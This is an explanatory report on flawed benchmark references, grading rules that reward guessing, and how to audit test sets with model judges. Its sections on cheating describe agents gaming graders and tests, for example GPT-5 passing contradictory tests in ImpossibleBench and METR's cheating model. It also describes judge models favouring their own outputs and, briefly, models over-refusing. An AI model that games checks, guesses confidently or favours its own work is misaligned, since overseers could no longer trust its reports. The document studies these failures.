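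A hand count of HH-RLHF gives a very different figure. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, looked only at the "harmless" portion, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies. They read about 4,200 of the preferred conversations, a random tenth of that portion, and classed 43.7% as harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing a string of symbols. The remaining 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model had declined or explained what was wrong with the request.

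Most of the gap between 43.7% and 6.6% comes from the choice of conversations. The harmless portion is about 27% of the dataset, so the overall rate would be about 12% if none of the preferred replies in the rest were harmful. The remaining difference could come from GPT-4o-mini's leniency, the restriction to single-turn conversations, or the human readers, who were the researchers and labelled each conversation only once. Like Kumar and colleagues' figures, the count isn't specific to the test split.

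In the same sample, the contamination rate ε is about 44% for a developer whose rules forbid only harmful content, and about 88% if the rules also require a competent answer.

### Customer-service agents

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests under a written company policy. Each reference is a list of actions the benchmark treats as correct. The paper separates references that clearly break the rules, because they contradict the policy on any reading, from references that take one side where the policy is ambiguous.

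Cao identifies two clear contradictions among the 50 airline tasks. In one, the reference changes a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids, and cancels reservations that meet none of the four conditions for cancelling. The resulting rate of 4% is a minimum, because Cao was mainly studying ambiguity and gives no full count of contradictions.

Another seven airline tasks depend on ambiguous wording. For instance, the policy lets the agent offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", but in two tasks the reference issues the certificate without any change or cancellation. Three models attempted each of these tasks four times and nearly always withheld the certificate, passing one task once in twelve attempts and the other not at all. If the airline means a change or cancellation to be a condition, those two references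 also break the rules, and the rate of rule-breaking references rises to 8%. The benchmark's maintainers have since revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks (58%), but that share doesn't measure how many references broke the rules, because some revisions had other causes, such as unclear instructions to the simulated customer.

### How the bad references get in

Many rule-breaking references broke no rule when they were written. The people who played the wizard were talking to another person and had little incentive to keep to the text. A wizard who claimed to love surfing may well have been telling the truth, but the same sentence becomes false when a developer uses it as the reference for a chatbot.

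The HH-RLHF crowdworkers also had different instructions from those later users might assume. For the helpful portion, they picked the more helpful reply, which may be why they preferred an offer to assist over a refusal to give out a home address. For the harmless portion, they had to pick the more harmful of two replies, judging only harm, and were given no definition of it. As a result, the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies range from some about violent crime to one asking what the crowdworker would write in alphabet soup.

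In both safety datasets, the preferred reply is the safer of two but may still be unsafe. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", because an annotator who sees two harmful replies must still prefer one. By GPT-4o-mini's labels, at least one reply was safe in 18.1% of all PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and the annotators preferred a safe reply in 17.8% of all pairs. They almost never missed a safe reply when there was one, which suggests that they were not careless. The mistake comes later, when someone treats the preferred reply as an example of good behaviour.

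Where the replies come from is therefore at least as important as who ranks them. In HH-RLHF, the replies came from language models. Suppose a model gives an acceptable reply with probability $p$, and an annotator sees two independent replies and always prefers an acceptable one if possible. The preferred reply still breaks the rules whenever both do, so

$$\varepsilon = (1-p)^2 .$$

The contamination rate is 1% for a model that behaves well 90% of the time, 25% for one that does so half the time, and 81% for one that does so only 10% of the time. In PKU-SafeRLHF, about 10% of all replies were safe, and the observed rate was 82.2%, close to the formula's prediction. In practice the two replies are rarely independent, because a prompt that draws out one bad reply tends to draw out another, which raises ε.

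A test set built from an older model's replies keeps that model's faults, even if newer models mostly no longer have them. The many failed replies in the harmless portion of HH-RLHF are probably an example. A GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset used "sorry" in 20% of its replies to a set of safety prompts, compared with 0.1% for a version trained only on the helpful portion. Chehbouni and colleagues think this is probably because the model is unable to come up with an answer in so many of the preferred replies.

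References can also become rule-breaking when the rules change. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, wanted a chatbot that would never make unsupported or personal statements, such as "I love dogs, too!" They used the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, which was collected without that rule. An automatic word search found the first person in 44% of the training replies, and a classifier predicted that only 23% followed from the source text. Both measures are crude, since a reply can contain "I" without inventing anything, but they show that many of the old replies broke the new rule.

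Rashkin and colleagues kept the original data and added labels to steer their models (the CTRL method in the table above). On test conversations about familiar topics, their T5 model used the first person in 49% of replies without the labels and 0.3% with them. Its BLEU score against the original references still rose with the labels, from 7.6 to 8.6. The steered model probably gained more by reusing the source text, which many references also quote, than it lost by avoiding personal remarks. Under a scoring method that follows the reference more closely, such as a model judge, the old references could have lowered its score much more.

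The flattery test could go wrong in the same way if the company wrote its rule against flattery after collecting the 1,000 pairs. In that case, the annotators who preferred the 80 flattering replies made no mistake. A test set can become outdated when the rules change, just as OpenAI's older models became outdated when its Model Spec changed.

Finally, a task writer can know the rules and still misapply them. This is probably what happened in the two airline tasks that contradict the policy. That policy has 24 conditional clauses, compared with 13 in the benchmark's retail policy, and some of them interact. For example, a change of cabin may affect whether the customer can change the flight. Having a language model write the tasks does not remove the problem, as the airline tests that Koren and colleagues examined show.

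## Can a benchmark reward banned behaviour when its references are sound?

A benchmark can reward banned behaviour even when every reference in its test set is sound, because scores also depend on the grading rule, which sets how many points each kind of output earns. If a quiz gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a model loses nothing by making something up, even if all the stored answers are correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that, under the company's Model Spec, it is better to admit uncertainty than to give confident information that may be wrong. A model that breaks this guideline by guessing can still gain points on the quiz.

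Benchmark maintainers have to find and change each item that has a rule-breaking reference. A bad grading rule applies to every item, so they can change the rule and grade the stored outputs again (rescoring) without changing any items. Rescoring works well if the old rule rewarded guessing, but only partly if it rewarded cheating, because the stored outputs don't show what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

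### Guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. A model that admits when it is unsure will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

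Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers who tune their models to do well on benchmarks end up with models that guess. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a model grades replies from 1 to 10, and the rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains invented facts. They conclude that an extra hallucination test, however good, can't do much while so many other benchmarks reward guessing.

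They propose a penalty instead. The instructions name a confidence threshold $t$, and a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(1-t) > (1-p)\,t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t.$$

For $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. At 90%, answering scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so it should answer, and at 75% it breaks even. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which looks like a slip, since 2 corresponds to $t = 2/3$. Setting $t = 0$ gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

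OpenAI published the counts for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and they are enough to rescore both.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty of 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

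Under ordinary grading, o4-mini is ahead by two points. It gave two more right answers but also 49 more wrong ones, so the order reverses if graders deduct more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) for each wrong answer. Rescoring this way doesn't require changing any questions or rerunning either model.

However, a penalty added afterwards doesn't show how a model would behave if the instructions stated the penalty. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to include the confidence threshold, $t$. With an unstated penalty, the ranking depends on a number the evaluator chose, and a model that rarely abstains may rank above a more cautious one under a light penalty but below it under a heavy one. Once the instructions state $t$, the best policy at every threshold is to answer when confidence is above $t$ and otherwise abstain.

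Sometimes an evaluator wants to study a model that hasn't been told the scoring rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before they answer. A wrong answer loses 4 points, so a product should answer only if it is at least 80% confident, but the products receive only the questions, not this rule. The scores therefore reflect how cautious each product is as shipped. A team that wants to know whether its model can adjust its caution on request will need to run the test again with the scoring rule stated.

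### Who has adopted penalties, and the objections

Some newer benchmarks penalise wrong answers from the start. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 factual questions to 36 models. They gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which corresponds to $t = 0.5$, and told the models that abstaining was better than being wrong. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy but came first on the penalised index, scoring 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. The published rates imply that GPT-5 got about 49% of all the questions wrong and Claude 4.1 Opus about 31%.

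Only three models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, but a developer who trained a model to score well on the index might produce one that refuses more.

The most practical objection to penalties is that they may make models too cautious. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, has evidence on both sides. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave sound descriptions in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer more often. That is clearly better for Llama's users. But on the same test, GPT-5-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-oss-20B declined between 49% and 56% of the questions, and a model that declines half of its users' questions isn't much help. The penalty formula partly guards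 against this, since a model misses a likely point whenever it declines a question it could probably answer. Whether these three were too cautious depends on how often they would have been right if they had answered.

Another objection is that models hallucinate for reasons that have little to do with benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues accept part of this, arguing that the first stage of training would produce errors even from error-free text. They blame grading for the errors that survive later training. But *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the reward models used in later training can also favour confident answers, and changing how benchmarks are scored would not remove that incentive. Kalai and colleagues also argue from incentives without training similar models under both grading rules, so it is hard to say how much hallucination the penalty would remove.

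*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more pessimistic view, based on a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These claims may be compatible. If hallucination means any mismatch with the true answer, "I don't know" presumably counts as one, even though it misleads nobody.

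Kalai and colleagues also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. The scheme penalises a date that is off by a day as much as a dangerous error about a medicine, and it has no obvious place for a hedged answer. They defend it as an improvement on using only right and wrong, which seems fair.

Adoption so far falls short of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. They wanted penalties in the established benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards, but *AA-Omniscience* and *Why RAGs Hallucinate* are new tests. Reiter, in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, doubts that good proposals for repairing benchmarks will catch on, because he thinks academic culture places little value on careful evaluation and companies use benchmark scores as marketing. He would rather measure how much models help real users.

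### Cheating

In an agent evaluation, a model uses tools to carry out a task such as repairing software, and the grader usually checks only the result. Even when the task and its intended solution are sound, a model can earn the points by satisfying the grader without doing the work.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched old evaluation records for such cases. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, which makes the result invalid as a measurement. They distinguish "grader gaming", in which the model exploits the scoring system, from "solution contamination", in which it comes across the answer during the test. Only grader gaming involves a fault in the grading rule. ("Contamination" has a third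 meaning here, separate from both leakage and ε.)

Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 0.3% of the records for Cybench and 4.8% for CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, both cybersecurity benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, they found grader gaming in 0.2% of the records and solution contamination in 0.1%. All four figures are lower bounds because the search could have missed cases. CAISI reports that unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

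The averages also hide differences between models. CAISI found grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified in only one of the five models, o4-mini, which passed five of 498 tasks that way. This raised its score by about one percentage point. Another of the models, o3, passed two tasks through solution contamination. NIST notes that such loopholes in effect penalise models that keep to the intent of the instructions.

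In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks. They found far higher rates on some benchmarks, with shortcuts in 67.0% of the records for one and 66.7% of the tasks in another. Not all of these shortcuts are misconduct. In one case, the agent got full marks by reproducing the best solution to a task, which was already public. The score is weak evidence of the agent's ability to find solutions, but a behaviour rule would not necessarily forbid what it did. NIST's definition also depends on the evaluator's intent, so neither audit directly measures how often models break their developers' rules.

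### One model, three time horizons

When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the effect on a score can be very large. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length is measured by how long the task takes a person, not by how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

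METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

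The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although the model, tasks and outputs are the same. METR considers none of them a robust measurement of what the model can do. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Counting cheating as failure removes the reward for it, which is what a developer with a rule against cheating would want. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Rescoring can't settle this, because the records don't contain an honest attempt. Shao and colleagues measure inflation as the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it, which usually requires another run with the shortcut removed or a trustworthy comparison score. Where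 they had such a comparison, inflation was between 0.45 and 1.00, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1.

METR fell back on other evidence. From benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

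### A test that only a cheat can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating without judging each case. They altered the tests that check the model's code in two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, so that the tests contradicted the written specification. In one task, the specification implies an answer of 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. They told the models to follow the specification and to stop and report any flawed tests. A model that passes must have broken those instructions, so the pass rate is the cheating rate and the ideal score is 0%.

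This is in effect a test set in which every reference breaks the rules (ε = 1). It does no harm because the researchers know about the fault and treat a higher score as a worse result. They also ran the original, correct repair and the unchanged code on the altered SWE-bench tasks, and dropped any task that either one passed. They could not run the same check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

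GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had altered a single value, and on 54% of those in which they had added a contradictory test. It cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a single altered value. All the models in the study date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current models.

On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the prompt. Their loosest prompt told models to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which is impossible on these tasks. Rates stayed above 85% when the prompt left out the demand to pass the tests, so the conflicting instructions do not explain most of the cheating. On the unaltered benchmark, the different prompts made no statistically significant difference to scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores would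 have had no reason to prefer the prompt that nearly eliminated cheating.

Cheating also fell when Zhong and colleagues let models flag a faulty SWE-bench task for a human and stop. On the contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Much like "I don't know" in a quiz, the flag gives a model that can't pass honestly an alternative to cheating.

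Evaluators have to detect cheating in the records of an ordinary benchmark before they can take away points for it. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding the affected attempts if cheating is rare, and using a model judge to mark them as failures if it is common. It also recommends sharing the records where possible. SWE-bench's public leaderboard keeps its records, so outsiders could check how a newly discovered loophole had affected earlier results.

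Detection is still imperfect. When Zhong and colleagues tested model judges, the judges caught 86–89% of the cheating on their LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench ones. At the SWE-bench rates, if cheating had raised a model's score by ten points, rescoring would still leave 3.5 to 5.8 of those points in place.

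## How can a team find the rule-breaking items in its own test set?

One person could read all 1,000 pairs in the flattery test in about 33 hours, at two minutes a pair. Many test sets are much larger, so teams usually have a model judge read everything and then check the judge's work by hand. The judge will miss some rule-breaking references and flag some sound ones, and much of the work is measuring how often it makes each mistake. The team first writes the rule as a yes-or-no question, then labels a random sample by hand, checks that its labellers agree, runs the judge on every item, and reads some of the items the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

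### Writing the question

"Does the preferred reply praise or agree with something faulty in the user's message without pointing out the fault?" is a better question for labellers than "Does the preferred reply flatter the user?", because careful readers will disagree about whether a reply that praises a good letter is flattery. Some cases remain unclear even with the better question, such as a reply that points out only one of two spelling mistakes in a job application. The team should decide in writing how to label these cases before labelling starts, or the labels will depend on who read which item.

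OpenAI goes further and writes a separate question for each prompt. In one prompt that Guo and Wolfe describe, a developer has told the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. Under the prompt's short rubric, only a single haiku complies.

They also tested the rubrics. For each prompt, they wrote hypothetical replies, which people labelled as compliant or not, and the automated grader scored the same replies using the rubric. When the grader and the people disagreed, a reviewer checked whether the mistake was in the rubric, in how the grader applied it, or in the human label. A team can test its flattery question the same way before using it on the real references. The main weakness is that replies written for a test are probably clearer cases than the ones annotators preferred.

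### Labelling a sample by hand

Suppose two people independently label the same 200 items, drawn at random from the 1,000. If they settle on 16 violations, the estimated contamination rate is 8%, with a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points.

Raw agreement between the two raters is misleading when violations are rare. If each flagged 8% of the items at random, they would still agree on about 85% of them (0.92² + 0.08²). Cohen's kappa, which would be about zero here, is a better measure. Agreement on preference labels is often low. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Those labellers judged which of two replies was better, and a narrower question should produce more agreement.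 If it doesn't, the question probably needs rewriting.

A team that wants a rate for the whole test set has to audit a random sample. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from OpenAI, describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, those that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of the 138. That rate may not hold for the other 362 problems, and if all of those were sound, the overall rate would be about 16%.

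Starting with the items a model fails is a sensible way to find tasks that nobody can solve, but on the flattery test it could miss rule-breaking items. A model that flatters would pass many of the items with flattering references, so those items would never be reviewed.

### Running a judge over everything

The judge now answers the same question about all 1,000 references. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound items it passes. The team estimates both by comparing the judge's answers with the hand labels. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the expected results are:

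| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking references | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Sound references | 28 | 892 | 920 |
| Total | 92 | 908 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the flagged items are sound, even though the judge wrongly flags only 3% of sound items, because sound items far outnumber bad ones. Deleting all 92 flagged items would leave 16 bad references among 908, or 1.8%, which is below the 3.5% that ranked the wrong model first in the earlier example. Reading the 92 before deleting any would let the team keep the 28 sound ones.

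These accuracy figures are plausible for a recent model on a well-defined question. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (0.968). Detecting flattery may be harder. Cost is rarely an obstacle. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) puts the cost of auditing 50 complex tasks with five models at under $15, though experts still have to review the findings.

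Using several judges doesn't guarantee a stricter audit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, describe a panel of three judges that had to approve each question unanimously. Two judges approved 99% and 92% of the questions they saw and the third approved 36%, so the third in effect made nearly all the decisions. Huang and colleagues replaced the panel after testing ten candidate judges on items with deliberate defects, such as a wrong answer key. Every competent candidate caught every defect. This test is a good way to reject a judge that approves everything, but a judge that passes it may still miss subtler defects.

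A model can also give different answers to the same question, and repeating the audit helps with this. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of medical test labels that ran the auditing model five times on each item. Guo and Wolfe similarly take the median of five grades. Repetition reduces random variation, but a judge that reliably mistakes warm praise for good manners will do so all five times.

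### Reading what the judge passed

A team naturally checks the flagged items because it has a list of them. But the 16 violations the judge missed are scattered among 908 items it did not flag.

Some questions in Huang and colleagues' collection from Taiwan's national examinations refer to a figure that is missing from the text, so nobody can answer them. The team removed 6,113 of these with an automatic filter that looks for phrases referring to a figure. When they checked for wrongful deletions, they found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the filter, which had removed questions about library science because the Chinese word for "library" begins with the character for "figure".

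After the first release, they noticed odd questions in some low-scoring subjects and reviewed all 148 subjects again. In this second pass, they withdrew another 2,180 questions, of which 85.8% depended on a missing figure. Some described an ultrasound image or a waveform and then asked what it showed. If all 6,113 original deletions were correct, the filter had caught at most about 77% of the figure-dependent questions found in the two passes. The missed ones made up less than 1% of the published set, but they were concentrated in subjects such as dentistry and electronics, so the problem was hard to see in overall scores.

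These questions were unanswerable rather than rule-breaking, but the same problem can occur in a search for flattery. A team that checks only the 92 flagged items can learn that 28 of them don't break the rules, but it can't tell whether it missed 16 violations or 160 among the unflagged items.

Checking a small sample of the passed items may not be enough either. A random 100 of the 908 has about a 15% chance of containing none of the 16 violations, while a random 300 is almost certain to contain one. It also helps to check extra items where violations are likely, such as prompts in which users share their own writing, as long as the team leaves those items out of its estimate of the overall rate.

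Human reviewers miss faults too. Three experts reviewed each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI's later audit still found many faults. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a model-assisted review and then a human one for its set of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that the model-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that the corrected release addressed errors in 42%. The 42% may include less serious errors, so the models didn't necessarily miss a tenth of the set, but the difference shows why a team shouldn't treat the number of flags as the final count.

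### Correcting the count

The judge flagged 9.2% of the items when the true contamination rate was 8%. If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can work back from one to the other. Let $f$ be the flagged share, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The judge flags a share $s$ of the violations and a share $1-c$ of the sound items, so

$$f = \varepsilon s + (1-\varepsilon)(1-c) = \varepsilon\,(s + c - 1) + (1 - c).$$

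Solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1} = \frac{0.092 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.062}{0.77} \approx 0.08.$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published it for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

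The raw count is only slightly too high in the example because the 16 misses offset more than half of the 28 false alarms. With this judge, the two kinds of error cancel at a contamination rate of about 13% (0.03/0.23). At lower rates, the raw share is too high. If the team repaired most of the test set and only 1% of the references still broke the rules, the judge would flag about 3.8%, and the team might wrongly conclude that the repair had largely failed.

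The accuracy of the corrected rate depends on the hand labels, and a random sample of 200 contains only about 16 violations, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity precisely. By the usual approximations, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 3.2 points, hardly better than the 3.4 from counting violations in the sample. So if the hand labels come from the same test set, the judge is much more useful for finding rule-breaking items than for estimating how many there are.

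Two methods can narrow the margin without more labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind, roughly estimating the two error rates, and then choosing the remaining items to narrow the margin as much as possible. For the flattery test, this means labelling mostly sound items, because even a small error in the specificity affects 920 of them. PPI++ starts from the hand count and adjusts it if the judge flagged a larger or smaller share of the sample than of the whole set. In the example, it would reduce the margin to about 2.3 points.

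Reusing a judge's error rates from an earlier test set saves labelling but is risky, because the correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both sets. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The denominator of the formula, $s + c - 1$, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, so using one model's error rates for the other would mean dividing by a number about four times too large or too small. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same error rates to both models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. A team therefore needs to measure the judge's error rates again whenever the test set's references come from a new source.

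The formula also fails if the judge flags almost nothing. With a specificity of 0.97, a flagged share of 2% gives an impossible contamination rate of about −1.3%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no problems in one batch of conversations with automated transaction agents, and concludes that such a result puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. A team whose judge flags nothing therefore still has to read some of the test set.

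### Reward-model voting

Wang and colleagues tried a way of finding doubtful preference pairs that needs no written rule. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, presented in a different random order each time. For each pair $i$, they calculated the average margin by which the ten models rated the preferred reply above the rejected one:

$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x_i, y_i^+) - r_m(x_i, y_i^-)\big].$$

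A negative average means that the models, on average, score the rejected reply higher. This happened for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models were trained on those labels. A refusal to give out a singer's home address had a margin of 9.16 over a reply that supplied one. The margin was close to zero for two replies to a request for a running routine that both just asked what the user was looking for.

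To check whether the margin was related to label accuracy, the researchers sorted the validation pairs, which they had kept out of training, by margin into groups of 500 and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 95.6% in the highest group. GPT-4 is not a perfect standard, but such a steep rise suggests that the margin is a good guide to which pairs to read first.

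Wang and colleagues then compared reward models trained in different ways, some with the suspect training labels flipped or softened. The models differed mainly on the validation pairs with unclear or probably wrong labels, so a developer who chose between them by overall accuracy would largely have been relying on the least trustworthy items. The ordinary reward model, trained on the unchanged labels, scored higher on the original validation labels than the models trained on cleaned data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learned the errors in the labels along with the real preferences.

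Voting is less suited to finding rule-breaking references than these results suggest. It flags a label when the label conflicts with what the models learned from the rest of the data. If the annotators consistently preferred flattery when users shared their own writing, all ten models could learn that preference and give the flattering references large positive margins. Voting works best on scattered mistakes, but rule-breaking references tend to follow a pattern, so voting can supplement the written question but shouldn't replace it.

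Newer methods rank suspect items differently, but their results still depend on who confirms the errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of the HH-RLHF test split in which Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 31.5% of the flagged items to be wrong, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. Gemini confirmed 191 errors. When judges from two other companies reviewed the same cases, at least two of the three judges agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. A team that relied on one judge could therefore get a list five times as long as a team that required all three to agree, and neither would know which list was more accurate.

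### When the auditor is also a contestant

The strongest available model is a convenient auditor for a test set, but it is often one of the models the test set will later compare. Suppose the auditor is model B from the earlier example, which chooses the flattering reply on 60% of the 80 bad items. If its audit judgements match those choices, it will flag 32 of the items and pass the 48 on which it earns points for flattery.

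After the team deletes the 32 items, B scores 88.6% on the remaining 968, and A, the more honest model, scores at most 86.0%. B's lead is at least as large as it was before the audit. If the team had used A as the auditor, the audit would have missed only four items and A would now lead by about two points, so the ranking depends on which model does the audit.

This is an extreme case, because a model asked explicitly about flattery will probably do better than its own preferences suggest. The hand-labelled sample also offers some protection, because B's sensitivity would be only 0.40, which should be noticeable even in a fairly small sample.

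A related problem arises if a model being tested, or one from the same family, wrote the references. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. Because this measure compares rankings of the same answer, a model can't appear biased merely by writing better answers.

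Clear criteria don't necessarily stop a model from favouring its own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used coding tests whose results a program could verify. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its judgements, yet it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. On another benchmark, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it. A judge with high overall accuracy can therefore still be seriously biased towards one source, so a team whose references come from several models should measure sensitivity separately for each.

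There is some evidence on the other side. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints, which carry no trace of anyone's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had chosen each set. It came back when the researchers labelled a set as the judge's own, whether or not the label was true. Removing names from references is therefore a sensible precaution, though Ansari and colleagues' results show that it isn't enough when the judge reads ordinary prose. (In their experiment, revealing the names actually weakened the bias slightly.)

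It can be hard to tell whether a grader's bias toward its own replies affects the scores. In OpenAI's evaluations on Guo and Wolfe's test, GPT-5 Thinking grades the models and also has the highest score, 89%, two points above the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking may follow the rules better, or it may favor its own replies, but a two-point gap on 596 prompts could also be chance. A grader from another company would help separate these explanations.

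OpenAI has a similar conflict of interest when it audits public benchmarks on which its models compete. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an automated screen flagged 286 tasks, agents built on OpenAI's Codex examined them, and a human researcher made the final decision. The researcher can clear a sound task that was flagged by mistake, but this step can't catch a broken task that the screen passed, perhaps because OpenAI's models solve it.

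The safest auditor is a model from a developer with no entry in the comparison. If that isn't possible, the team can use auditors from at least two developers and have people settle the disagreements. It should also publish the list of removed items, as Huang and colleagues do, so that others can see which entries gained from the removals.

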